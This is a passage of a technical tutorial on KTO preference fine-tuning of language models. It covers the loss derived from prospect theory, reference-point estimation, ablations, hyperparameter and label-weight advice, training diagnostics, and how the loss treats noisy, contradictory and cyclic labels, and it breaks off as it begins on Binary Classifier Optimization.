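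$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda\,|x|^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}$$

For most people λ is above 1, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. α is below 1, so each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. If λ is 2 and α is 0.9, winning $100 is worth 63.1 and losing it is worth −126.2. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 63.1 − 0.2 × 126.2 = 25.2, the same as a certain gain of about $36.

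In the full theory, people also misjudge probabilities. They might treat a 20% chance of the largest prize as if it were 30%. KTO leaves this out.

### The loss

KTO treats the implied reward s(y) as the outcome. A desirable answer counts as a gain when its implied reward is above the reference point, and an undesirable answer counts as a gain when its implied reward is below it. The loss for one labelled answer is

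$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \big[\, 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y) - z_0)\big) \big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U \, \big[\, 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - s(y))\big) \big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two labels, both 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model for the prompt. It equals the average implied reward of the trained model's own answers. Training averages the loss over all labelled answers.

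The table works through two answers, which could belong to different prompts, with β = 0.1, z₀ = 1 and both weights at 1.

| Step | Desirable answer | Undesirable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the trained model | −44 | −69 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −60 |
| Implied reward | 6 | −9 |
| Distance past the reference point, in the right direction | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − (−9) = 10 |
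| Distance × β | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| σ of that number | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| Loss | 0.378 | 0.269 |

The average loss for the two is 0.323. At the start of training, both implied rewards and the reference point are zero, so every answer has a loss of 0.5.

The gradient pushes a desirable answer's log-probability up and an undesirable answer's down, with strength λβσ(1 − σ). The strength is greatest at the reference point, where it equals 0.025 for β = 0.1, and approaches zero far from that point on either side. It is 0.0235 for the desirable answer above and 0.0197 for the undesirable one.

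β sets how quickly the push fades. With β = 0.1 it has halved once an answer is 17.6 from the reference point. With β = 0.5 this happens at 3.5, and with β = 0.05 at 35. As in DPO, a small β therefore allows more drift from the reference model.

DPO fits the same framework. Its reference point is the implied reward of the rejected answer in the pair, and its value function is log σ, which doesn't flatten when the preferred answer's implied reward is far below that reference point.

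KTO keeps less of prospect theory than its name suggests. Its logistic function has the right S shape, but its weights depend on an answer's label, not on whether the answer is currently a gain or a loss. The default weights produce no loss aversion, and the recommended settings lean towards desirable answers, the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value monetary gambles. Prospect theory motivates the loss function, but the case for using it has to rest on how well the resulting models perform.

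### What the reference point does

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point stops the model from raising the reward of desirable answers indiscriminately, because doing so would also raise the KL divergence, cancelling the gain. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one of them desirable, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows what happens as the trained model increasingly favours the desirable answer.

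| Probability of the desirable answer | Its implied reward | KL divergence | Distance above the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

At 99% the loss on the desirable answer is almost back to its starting value, although the model now nearly always writes that answer. Training doesn't reverse, because each update treats the reference point z₀ as a constant and so has no gradient that would lower it. z₀ only changes an answer's position on the curve, and therefore the size of the next update. So a flat loss on desirable answers is weak evidence that training has stalled.

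### Estimating the reference point

To calculate z₀ exactly, a developer would have to keep sampling answers from the model during training, which is slow. KTO borrows answers that are already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer from the next record, and the last prompt with the first answer, then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

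Here m is the number of records that the hardware processes together. If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is their average, 1. If the rewards are −3, 1, −2 and 0, the average is −1, and KTO uses zero instead because a true KL divergence is never negative.

Using mismatched answers requires an extra forward pass, which the correct pairs would avoid because training already computes their implied rewards. But developers often choose the answers in the correct pairs as clear examples of good or bad, so their implied rewards are unusually high or low.

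The estimate is biased for several reasons. The borrowed answers don't come from the model being trained and don't answer the prompt. All the records in a batch share one estimate, although the true value differs between prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate, and it falls if the model has learned to avoid certain undesirable answers after any prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards answers they had recently judged. Even if so, nothing suggests that the two biases are alike.

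The estimate can be set to zero in one common case, when the developer first fine-tunes the model on the same answers that KTO will treat as desirable and uses the result as the reference model. The estimate then quickly falls towards zero anyway, and dropping it saves the extra pass. If the developer did no fine-tuning, or used other data for it, they should keep the estimate.

The order of the records also matters. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to KTO in its open-source training library TRL, says that TRL chooses the borrowed answers in advance from neighbouring records and therefore reads the data in a fixed order. A file sorted by label will produce batches with only one kind of label. If a developer splits pairs by hand and leaves the two halves next to each other, the borrowed answer may be the other answer to the same prompt, so it isn't mismatched. Shuffling the file once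 before training avoids both problems.

Some later work drops the mismatched pairs. *PIPA* (2025), which proposes a different loss, argues that these pairs add a step and slow training. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to models that refine a whole answer at once instead of writing it left to right. They can't compute the implied reward exactly for these models, so they approximate it and use its average over the answers in the batch as the reference point. This requires no extra computation, and they prove that it adds the least noise to the scores of any baseline shared by the whole batch.

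That proof covers noise, not the quality of the trained model. The batch average has a weakness when the labels are unbalanced. For example, if a batch has one desirable answer at +10 and ten undesirable ones at −10, the average is −8.2. The undesirable answers are then only 1.8 below the reference point and still get a nearly full push, while the desirable answer is 18.2 above it and gets about half of one.

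### Which parts of the loss matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's design by changing one part at a time. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for one pass over UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on school math problems (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, BBH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
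| Standard KTO (β = 0.1, both weights 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 |
| Value function concave everywhere (log σ, as in DPO) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 |
| Straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 29.5 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
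| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Without the reference point, BBH fell by 3.6 points and GSM8K by 4.0. The starting model had been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, so estimating the reference point should help here. The shape of the value function mattered more. With the concave version, BBH fell by 9.4 points and GSM8K by 11.0. With a straight line, whose slope never flattens, BBH dropped to 6.1, far below the starting model.

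The smaller differences deserve caution. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. If so, the 4.0-point drop is eight questions, and each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 11.0-point drop would be 22 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended answers, removing the reference point lowered the win rate only from 12.5% to 12.1%, while the concave version lowered it to 7.4%.

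In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version of KTO and compared concave, convex and logistic value functions. They report that the S-shaped logistic function also worked best for images.

Leaving out the reference model saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. A better way to save memory is to compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which works because the model never changes during standard KTO. TRL has an option for this, and so does *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the training code that accompanied the KTO paper. The HALOs guide also includes a simplified KTO loss, labelled as a dummy, to show how to add a new method. It is unsuitable for real training because it computes a separate reference point for each label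 from that label's own answers.

### Learning rate, batch size and β

KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best value is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO, because KTO's rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be much smaller. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5e-6 with the AdamW optimizer, compared with a DPO default of 5e-7. They recommend lower values for smaller models and higher values for larger ones. In most of their own experiments, however, they ran every method at DPO's learning rate to keep the comparison fair.

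Software guides tend to use lower learning rates than the paper. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommended a range that included the paper's value, but its example used the bottom of the range. The current edition sets a default of 1e-6 and says that anything above that is too high for most models at β = 0.1. Ludwig, another open-source training library, uses 5e-7 in its example.

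| Source | Learning rate | Records processed together | Records per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 5e-6 at 8 billion parameters | at least 2 | 8 to 128 |
| Hugging Face, older edition | 5e-7 to 5e-6 | no advice | 8 to 32 |
| Hugging Face, current edition | usually at most 1e-6 at β = 0.1 | at least 4 | 16 to 128 |
| Ludwig, example | 5e-7 | 2 | 16 |

The library guides give no experiments to support their lower maximum learning rate, and the paper's value comes from a search over settings on one dataset. A sensible test is to do short runs at 1e-6 and 5e-6 and keep the higher rate only if the implied reward of desirable answers does not fall. For small datasets, Hugging Face advises more passes over the data rather than a learning rate outside the range of 5e-7 to 5e-6.

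The third column of the table matters because KTO estimates the reference point from the records that the hardware processes together. Developers often reach a large batch by adding up gradients from several smaller batches, but accumulating gradients doesn't improve the estimate. In Ludwig's example, each update uses 16 records, but every estimate comes from two mismatched pairs.

The right β depends on how good the reference model already is. The default of 0.1 works in most cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for a strong reference model, which training should not move far. These are their best settings on UltraFeedback, all with a learning rate of 5e-6:

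| Model | β | AlpacaEval win rate | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned first | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.25 | 18.86 | 64.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, fine-tuned first | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 |

"Best" here means best on balance across several benchmarks. For Qwen, skipping the fine-tuning step raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered the BBH score by 12 points. A developer should therefore choose the setting using a test that resembles the intended use.

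### One desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones

Unpaired data is rarely balanced. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D \, n_D}{\lambda_U \, n_U} \;\le\; 1.5$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers. If both weights are 1, the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable answers is 0.1, and the undesirable answers dominate training. With λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15, which puts the ratio between 1 and 1.5. Hugging Face sets the upper limit of the ratio at 4:3, so λ_D would be at most 13.3. If the counts were reversed, λ_D would stay at 1 and λ_U would be between 6.7 and 10.

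The best ratio within the range varied between datasets. For UltraFeedback it was 1:1, and in the ablation table the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 45.4 when λ_D rose to 1.33. For data drawn from three other collections, including Anthropic's helpful-harmless set, 4:3 worked best whichever label was rarer. It is reasonable to start at 1:1 and try 4:3 in a second run.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that desirable answers deserve the extra weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. When Jindal and colleagues removed part of the data, they similarly found that their model benefited more from desirable examples than from undesirable ones. A ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers. It can lower scores elsewhere, and BBH fell to 30.5 on UltraFeedback with λ_D = 0.5.

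Even with weights, some batches may contain no desirable answers. If one answer in eleven is desirable, a random batch of 32 has about three desirable answers, and 5% of batches have none. With batches of 8, 47% have none, so almost half the updates only make answers less likely. Li and colleagues had 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images, and they controlled the mix by choosing how often to draw from each group. The same approach would put some desirable answers in every batch of text. A developer who does this should calculate the weights from the sampled mix, not the original file, or the correction will apply twice.

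A large weight also amplifies labeling mistakes. At λ_D = 13.3, one bad answer wrongly marked desirable counts as much as about 13 undesirable answers, so the rarer label should be checked by hand. If each record has its own weight, as in ToolRec, n_D and n_U should be the sums of those weights.

Some datasets contain only desirable or only undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on desirable answers alone and got results close to supervised fine-tuning when β was small. Hugging Face says that some users have trained on undesirable answers alone, and advises a conservative learning rate. Training on undesirable answers alone makes those answers less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace them.

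### Signs that training is going wrong

In a healthy run, the implied reward of undesirable answers falls and that of desirable answers rises or stays level. The reward of desirable answers may well stay level if the reference model has already had preference training, because there is less to improve. If both rewards fall, the learning rate is probably too high.

As with DPO, the loss doesn't show this. With β = 0.1 and a reference point of zero, KTO's average loss is 0.463 when the implied rewards of the desirable and undesirable answers are +3 and 0, and 0.464 when they are −2 and −5. The losses are so close because the logistic curve is almost straight near the reference point.

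TRL reports the average reward for each label, and these are the curves to watch. The reported rewards are multiplied by β, so −0.4 at β = 0.1 means an implied reward of −4, and the model has become about 55 times less likely to write the answer. Hugging Face says that a growing margin between the two labels indicates improvement, but the margin can grow while both curves fall. If the average for desirable answers falls from −0.1 to −0.8 and the average for undesirable answers falls from −0.3 to −1.5, the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.7 even though the model has become much less likely to write the desirable answers.

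TRL also reports the estimated reference point. A value near zero is normal after fine-tuning on the same data. Otherwise, it may mean that the average of the mismatched pairs is negative and KTO has replaced it with zero, in which case the model has become less likely to produce this kind of text in general. A value that keeps climbing means the model is drifting away from the reference model.

TRL's default length limit can damage the data without affecting any of these curves. It cuts each record, prompt and answer together, to 1,024 tokens by removing the end. The average HelpSteer3 context and answer total about 4,300 characters, or very roughly 1,080 tokens, so even an average record would lose the end of its answer but keep the label someone gave to the full answer. A developer should measure the record lengths and raise the limit before training.

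### Updating the reference model during training

The biggest recent change to KTO training is an online version from Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original KTO paper. Standard KTO is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of answers that other models or people wrote. In the online version, the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model labels them. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the online versions of DPO, KTO and a third method won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often on AlpacaEval as the offline versions.

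Their method, humanline, closes that gap on a fixed dataset with two changes. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with the trained model as it was before the latest update. It also limits how far any single token can move the implied reward by keeping the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two models between 0.22 and 4.48. Liu and colleagues present this limit as a substitute for prospect theory's probability distortion, which KTO left out, but acknowledge that this assumes people misjudge text the way they misjudge money. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, though matching the online version took both changes.

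TRL has a similar-sounding option, but it blends the trained model into the reference model every 512 steps by default, following an earlier method. Liu and colleagues found that copying the trained model after its update, as that family of methods does, worked worse than copying it before the update.

Humanline needs its own tuning, because the best learning rate or gradient limit could be anywhere from a tenth to four times the usual value. Updating the reference model at every step roughly doubled the running time of the third method, GRPO, and it means a developer can no longer store the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. Training on the quarter of answers that were least likely under the starting model also gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Before training, a developer can check how likely the answers are under that model.

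Updating the reference model so often should also change how KTO behaves. If the reference model is only one step behind, implied rewards stay close to zero, so every answer stays near the steepest part of the curve and the push hardly ever fades. The reported rewards then measure only the change since the last copy, so a developer has to measure drift against a saved copy of the original model. More importantly, Ethayarajh and colleagues credit the fading push with protecting KTO from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained on labels from a reward model, so a developer with noisy human labels should test humanline on a small sample of them first.

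## What KTO does with mislabelled, contradictory and cyclic data

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, one reason KTO can do as well as DPO on the same data is that it "implicitly ignores noisy and intransitive data". That is partly true. KTO gives less weight to a label that contradicts the implied reward, but at the usual settings it does so only when the contradiction is very large. When labels on the same answers contradict each other, KTO pushes the model towards the majority's choice. The labels from a cycle cancel out only if desirable and undesirable labels have equal weight.

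### Mislabelled answers

The claim about noise rests on the paper's Proposition 4.1. An answer's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its implied reward moves further from the reference point in either direction. The only condition is that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded, so that it can't offset the shrinking weight on it.

To compare this with DPO, let m be the scaled margin, which is positive when the implied rewards agree with the label and negative when they contradict it. For DPO, m is β times the gap between the two answers' implied rewards. For KTO, it is β times the answer's distance past the reference point in the labelled direction. Leaving out β and the label weights, the two methods multiply the gradient by

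$$w_{\text{DPO}} = 1 - \sigma(m), \qquad w_{\text{KTO}} = \sigma(m)\,[1 - \sigma(m)]$$

| Scaled margin | Distance at β = 0.1 | DPO weight | KTO weight | KTO weight as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 50 on the wrong side | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3% |
| −3 | 30 on the wrong side | 0.953 | 0.045 | 18% |
| −1 | 10 on the wrong side | 0.731 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 100% |
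| 1 | 10 on the right side | 0.269 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 3 | 30 on the right side | 0.047 | 0.045 | 18% |

Developers can raise KTO's learning rate to make up for its smaller weights, so the last column gives each method's weight as a share of its maximum. At a margin of −3, DPO still applies 95% of its maximum weight to a wrong label, while KTO applies 18% of its maximum.

But a distance of 30 is very large. Implied rewards are natural logarithms, measured in nats, so a fall of 30 makes an answer about 10 trillion times less likely than under the reference model. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so each wrong label begins with the maximum weight. It keeps 94% of that weight when the implied reward is 5 nats on the wrong side for that label, and 79% at 10 nats.

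A 30-nat change is easier to reach in a long answer because the implied reward adds up over tokens. Each token's probability has to fall by only about 6% in a 500-token answer, but by a factor of about 400 in a five-token answer. Any protection KTO gives against wrong labels therefore applies mostly to long answers.

How quickly KTO discounts a wrong label also depends on the direction of the mistake. The reference point is never below zero, and it rises as the model drifts. Suppose it has reached 10 nats. A bad answer wrongly marked desirable reaches a margin of −3 when its implied reward falls to −20, but a good answer wrongly marked undesirable reaches that margin only when its implied reward rises to +40. KTO is therefore slower to discount good answers wrongly marked undesirable, which are the main error from splitting pairs when most of the model's answers are good.

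### Hard examples with correct labels

The weight depends on the label and the implied reward, not on whether the label is right, so a correct label on something the model has not yet learned loses weight in the same way as a wrong one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO could ignore difficult examples that the model needs, and so underfit complicated preferences. They suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. At β = 0.05, an answer 30 nats on the wrong side has a margin of −1.5 and gets 60% of the maximum weight, instead of 18% at β = 0.1. But a lower β also restores the weight of wrong labels.

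*LaneRoPE* (2026), which adapts language models to reason and write in several parallel streams, ran into this problem because its adapted model started out somewhat different from the reference model, the unmodified base model. The paper argues that a loss that flattens on both sides would give no gradient until the two models matched precisely, so it replaces KTO's logistic function with one that flattens on only one side. "No gradient" is an overstatement, since an answer 30 nats away still gets 18% of the maximum gradient at the paper's β of 0.1, but the concern is reasonable for any model that starts far from its reference model.

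The best evidence that the fading weight helps is the ablation described earlier, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with log σ. That version weights each answer by 1 − σ(m), exactly as DPO weights a pair, and it scored much lower on reasoning and school mathematics. But the experiment didn't vary the number of wrong labels, so KTO's higher scores could come from something other than its handling of wrong labels, such as less drift on answers that are merely hard.

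A developer can test the effect by deliberately flipping 5% of the labels and recording the scaled margins of the flipped examples during training. If most of these margins stay between −1 and 1, KTO is training on the wrong labels at close to full strength.

### Random errors and biased ones

KTO's symmetric weight does more to protect it from random errors. The weight is the same at m and −m, so a right label and a wrong label on the same answer push the model equally hard in opposite directions.

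Suppose 20% of the labels on many similar examples are wrong at random, and training has brought the margin to 2 in the correct direction. DPO would push the margin back down to 1.39, because its right and wrong labels balance at a predicted preference of 80%, as shown earlier. With KTO, right and wrong labels both have a weight of 0.105, so the net push is 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.063 and the margin keeps growing, though more slowly than it would if every label were correct.

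*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves a general version of this for paired data. It calls a loss symmetric if the loss at m and the loss at −m always add up to the same constant. For KTO with both weights at 1, the two are 1 − σ(m) and σ(m), which add up to 1. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon$$

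KTO's loss on noisy labels is its loss on clean labels, scaled down and shifted by a constant. Whichever of two models has the lower loss on clean labels therefore also has the lower loss on noisy ones, as long as the share of flipped labels, ε, is below 50%. Unlike robust DPO, KTO doesn't require the developer to know ε.

The proof also covers pairs in which one of the two possible verdicts is wrong more often than the other, because swapping the positions of the two answers flips the label, so the two error rates average out. KTO labels single answers, which can't be swapped this way, so its error rates don't average out. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 40% of the truly desirable answers undesirable and make no mistakes on the others. The truly desirable answers then get 60% of their push up and 40% down, a net 20%, while the truly undesirable answers keep their full push. The model learns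 mostly what to avoid. Raising λ_D to 2.33 would restore the balance, but a developer would know to do this only after measuring the error rate for each label separately.

Biased errors are worse than random ones. The biased judge described earlier favours the longer answer in 60% of the pairs where the shorter one is better. If a developer splits those pairs into single labels, 60% of the labels on the longer answers are desirable. DPO would settle at a 60% preference for the longer answer, but KTO would keep pushing towards it for as long as training lasts, because the symmetry that stops random errors from capping the model's confidence also removes the cap when most labels are wrong.

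### Contradictory labels

The paper's claim about intransitivity rests on its Theorem 4.3, which, as noted earlier, concerns contradictory labels on one pair and not a cycle. A share p of the labels, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B to A. The theorem has two parts:

- If $p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$, the best model under the DPO loss writes B, the minority's choice, more often than A.
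- If desirable and undesirable labels have equal weight, a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B.

The first part follows from where DPO stops. Its loss is lowest when the predicted preference for A equals p, and solving for the model's probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, 60% of the labels prefer A, and the reference model writes A 20% of the time. The odds of A are 1.5 to 1 in the labels and 0.25 to 1 in the reference model. At β = 1, DPO's best model has odds of 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so it writes A 27% of the time, which is more often than the reference model but still less often than B. At β = 0.1, DPO raises the label odds to the tenth power, so the model's odds are 57.7 × 0.25 = 14.4 and it writes A about 94% of the time. A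 becomes the more likely answer when β falls below 0.29, which is well above the usual setting of 0.1.

The table repeats the calculation for other majorities, with the same reference model.

| Labels that prefer A | DPO's best model writes A, β = 1 | DPO's best model writes A, β = 0.1 | Net share of KTO's labels pushing towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 21% | 27% | 2% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 10% |
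| 60% | 27% | 94% | 20% |
| 70% | 37% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | more than 99.9% | 80% |

With β = 0.1 and a reference model like this one, the theorem's bad case occurs only when preferences are split almost evenly. It can occur with less even splits when the answers are long, because the reference model's log-probabilities for two long answers can easily differ by 10 nats. At a 60 to 40 split and β = 0.1, DPO closes a gap of only 4 nats.

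An exact RLHF optimum would also have these probabilities if its reward model fitted the 60 to 40 split, because the KL penalty keeps the trained model near the reference model. Whether this result counts as a failure depends on how much a developer trusts the reference model when the labels are close to even. DPO ranks the two answers correctly in every row, since A's implied reward is always higher than B's.

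### Comparing an optimum with an update

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update, but DPO's first update also favours the majority. The predicted preference for A is 50% at the start of training, so the net push towards A is proportional to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. DPO keeps pushing towards A until the predicted preference reaches 60%. In the example with β = 1, it stops there, before A becomes the more likely answer.

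KTO doesn't stop. When a developer splits these pairs, 60% of A's labels are desirable and 40% are undesirable, and for B the shares are reversed. With both weights at 1, the combined loss for the two answers is

$$1 - (2p-1)\,\big[\sigma(u_A) - \sigma(u_B)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,(s - z_0)$$

Raising A's implied reward or lowering B's always reduces this loss. If the reference point z₀ stays fixed, no finite pair of rewards minimizes it, and according to the proof in the paper's appendix, the optimal KTO model produces only A.

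With KTO, the size of the majority affects only the speed of training. A 51 to 49 split and a 90 to 10 split lead to the same result, although the initial gradient is 40 times as large for the second. In DPO's optimal model, the gap between the two implied rewards reflects how divided the annotators were. KTO's final gap also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a developer can't infer the annotators' split from it.

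In real training, z₀ rises as the model drifts, so in the two-answer example at β = 1 the loss is lowest with A at about 88%. But the updates don't take the rise into account, as explained earlier, so they keep pushing A past 88%.

Unequal weights change the result again. An answer's implied reward rises if its share of desirable labels is above

$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

With equal weights this threshold is 50%. With λ_D = 2 and λ_U = 1 it is 33%, so training makes both A, with 60% desirable labels, and B, with 40%, more likely, while making other answers less likely. With λ_D = 13.33, the weight Ethayarajh and colleagues used after discarding 90% of the desirable labels, the threshold is 7%. Training then makes an answer more likely even if only one in ten of its raters approved of it.

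### The objection to majority rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that when people disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the output the majority prefers, a rule that many theories of fairness reject. They mention the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off people do under them. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a model that always writes short answers fails the same 40% every time.

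They also worry that the public datasets they trained on don't represent the wider population, so the majority in the data may be a minority among users. They add that a widely used model trained this way could make people's preferences more alike, since the models people use also influence what they prefer.

The objection also applies to DPO, but how strongly depends on β. At β = 0.1, DPO turns a 60 to 40 split in the labels into a 94% preference for the majority answer, even though the reference model favoured the other one. At β = 1, with a reference model that writes both answers equally often, DPO's best model writes A 60% of the time, matching the labels. No setting of β makes KTO do this, because β changes how quickly the push fades but not its direction.

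Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that because single labels are cheaper to collect, a developer can gather feedback from under-represented groups and train a separate model for each. That would avoid the majority rule between groups the developer can identify, but it wouldn't help when people in the same group disagree.

### Cycles

Take the simplest cycle, with one label on each pair, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Splitting the pairs gives six single labels:

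| Pair | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A | B |
| B over C | B | C |
| C over A | C | A |

When a three-answer cycle is split into six labels, each answer is desirable once and undesirable once. These two labels push the answer's implied reward equally hard in opposite directions, so with equal weights they cancel at any value of that reward. The average loss on the six labels is 0.5 whatever the model does. The labels therefore have no effect on KTO training, but nothing in the loss detects the cycle. Labels cancel in the same way when one person likes an answer and another dislikes it, without any cycle.

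In practice the cancellation is approximate, because an answer's two labels may fall in batches with different estimates of the reference point. If the estimates are 1 and 3 nats and the answer's implied reward is zero, the difference at β = 0.1 is about 2% of a single push. The cancellation also requires both answers from each pair. If a developer keeps only one answer from each of the three pairs, the three labels can't all cancel, and the remaining push depends on which answers the developer happened to keep.

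DPO reaches a similar result in a different way. Its loss on the three pairs is lowest when A, B and C have equal implied rewards, so its best model keeps the three answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The two methods differ when something other than these pairs changes one answer's implied reward. Suppose training on other prompts raises A's implied reward to 10 while B and C stay at zero, with β = 0.1. In DPO, the label for A over B pushes A's reward up with a weight of 0.27, and the label for C over A pushes it down with a weight of 0.73, so it falls back towards the others. In KTO, the two pushes on A still cancel, so its reward stays at 10.

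With unequal weights, the cycle affects KTO's updates. At λ_D = 1.33 and λ_U = 1, each answer gets a net upward push a quarter as strong as the push from a single desirable label. At λ_D = 0.75 and λ_U = 1, all three get a net downward push. The weights therefore determine whether the model writes these three answers more or less often, though the labels don't indicate whether the answers are good. If the three start at the same implied reward, their relative proportions stay about the same. Otherwise, the answer closest to the reference point moves fastest.

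Most real cycles would be uneven, and then even equal weights don't cancel. In the example used earlier to compare training goals, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. After splitting, the share of an answer's labels that are desirable is its average win rate:

| Answer | Desirable labels | Net push from KTO, equal weights | Share in the Nash equilibrium |
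|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% down | 33% |
| B | 55% | 10% up | 50% |
| C | 55% | 10% up | 17% |

KTO pushes A towards zero and raises B and C equally. A Bradley-Terry reward model with a very small β leads to the same result, because both methods use only the average win rates. The equilibrium model still writes A a third of the time because A is the only answer that beats B, which the average win rates don't show.

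### Why single labels can't contain a cycle

Single labels sort answers into two groups. This is a ranking with ties, so it can't contain a cycle, though the people who gave the labels may still have cyclic preferences.

The three annotators in the Condorcet example rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each marks their top two answers desirable, every answer gets two desirable labels and one undesirable label, and KTO with equal weights pushes all three up. If each marks only their favourite desirable, every answer gets one desirable label and two undesirable ones, and KTO pushes all three down. The rankings and the majority cycle are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the annotators' standard for an acceptable answer.

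In both cases the three answers have identical label counts, as they would if annotators agreed that the answers were equally good. Comparisons can distinguish disagreement from indifference, because the three rankings produce a majority cycle, while annotators who see no difference would report ties or choose at random. A developer who trains on single labels but needs to know whether annotators want different things should therefore collect repeated comparisons on a sample of prompts, particularly those where several answers get similarly mixed labels.

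## Other ways to train on unpaired feedback

Researchers were training on single labelled answers years before KTO. Unlikelihood training, from 2019, gives a word the model should avoid the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. The training pressure against the word is proportional to p, so it weakens as the word becomes less likely. Control tokens use the ordinary training loss. Developers put one marker before desirable answers and another before undesirable ones, train the model to predict all of the text, and then always supply the desirable marker when people use the model. In their basic form, neither method uses a reference model to limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. Most later methods do, and they differ mainly in what they compare a single answer with.

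### Binary Classifier Optimization

The most direct use of desirable and undesirable labels is to train a classifier that predicts them. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn the language model itself into that classifier. Its score for an answer is the implied reward s(y), scaled by β, minus a reference point δ:

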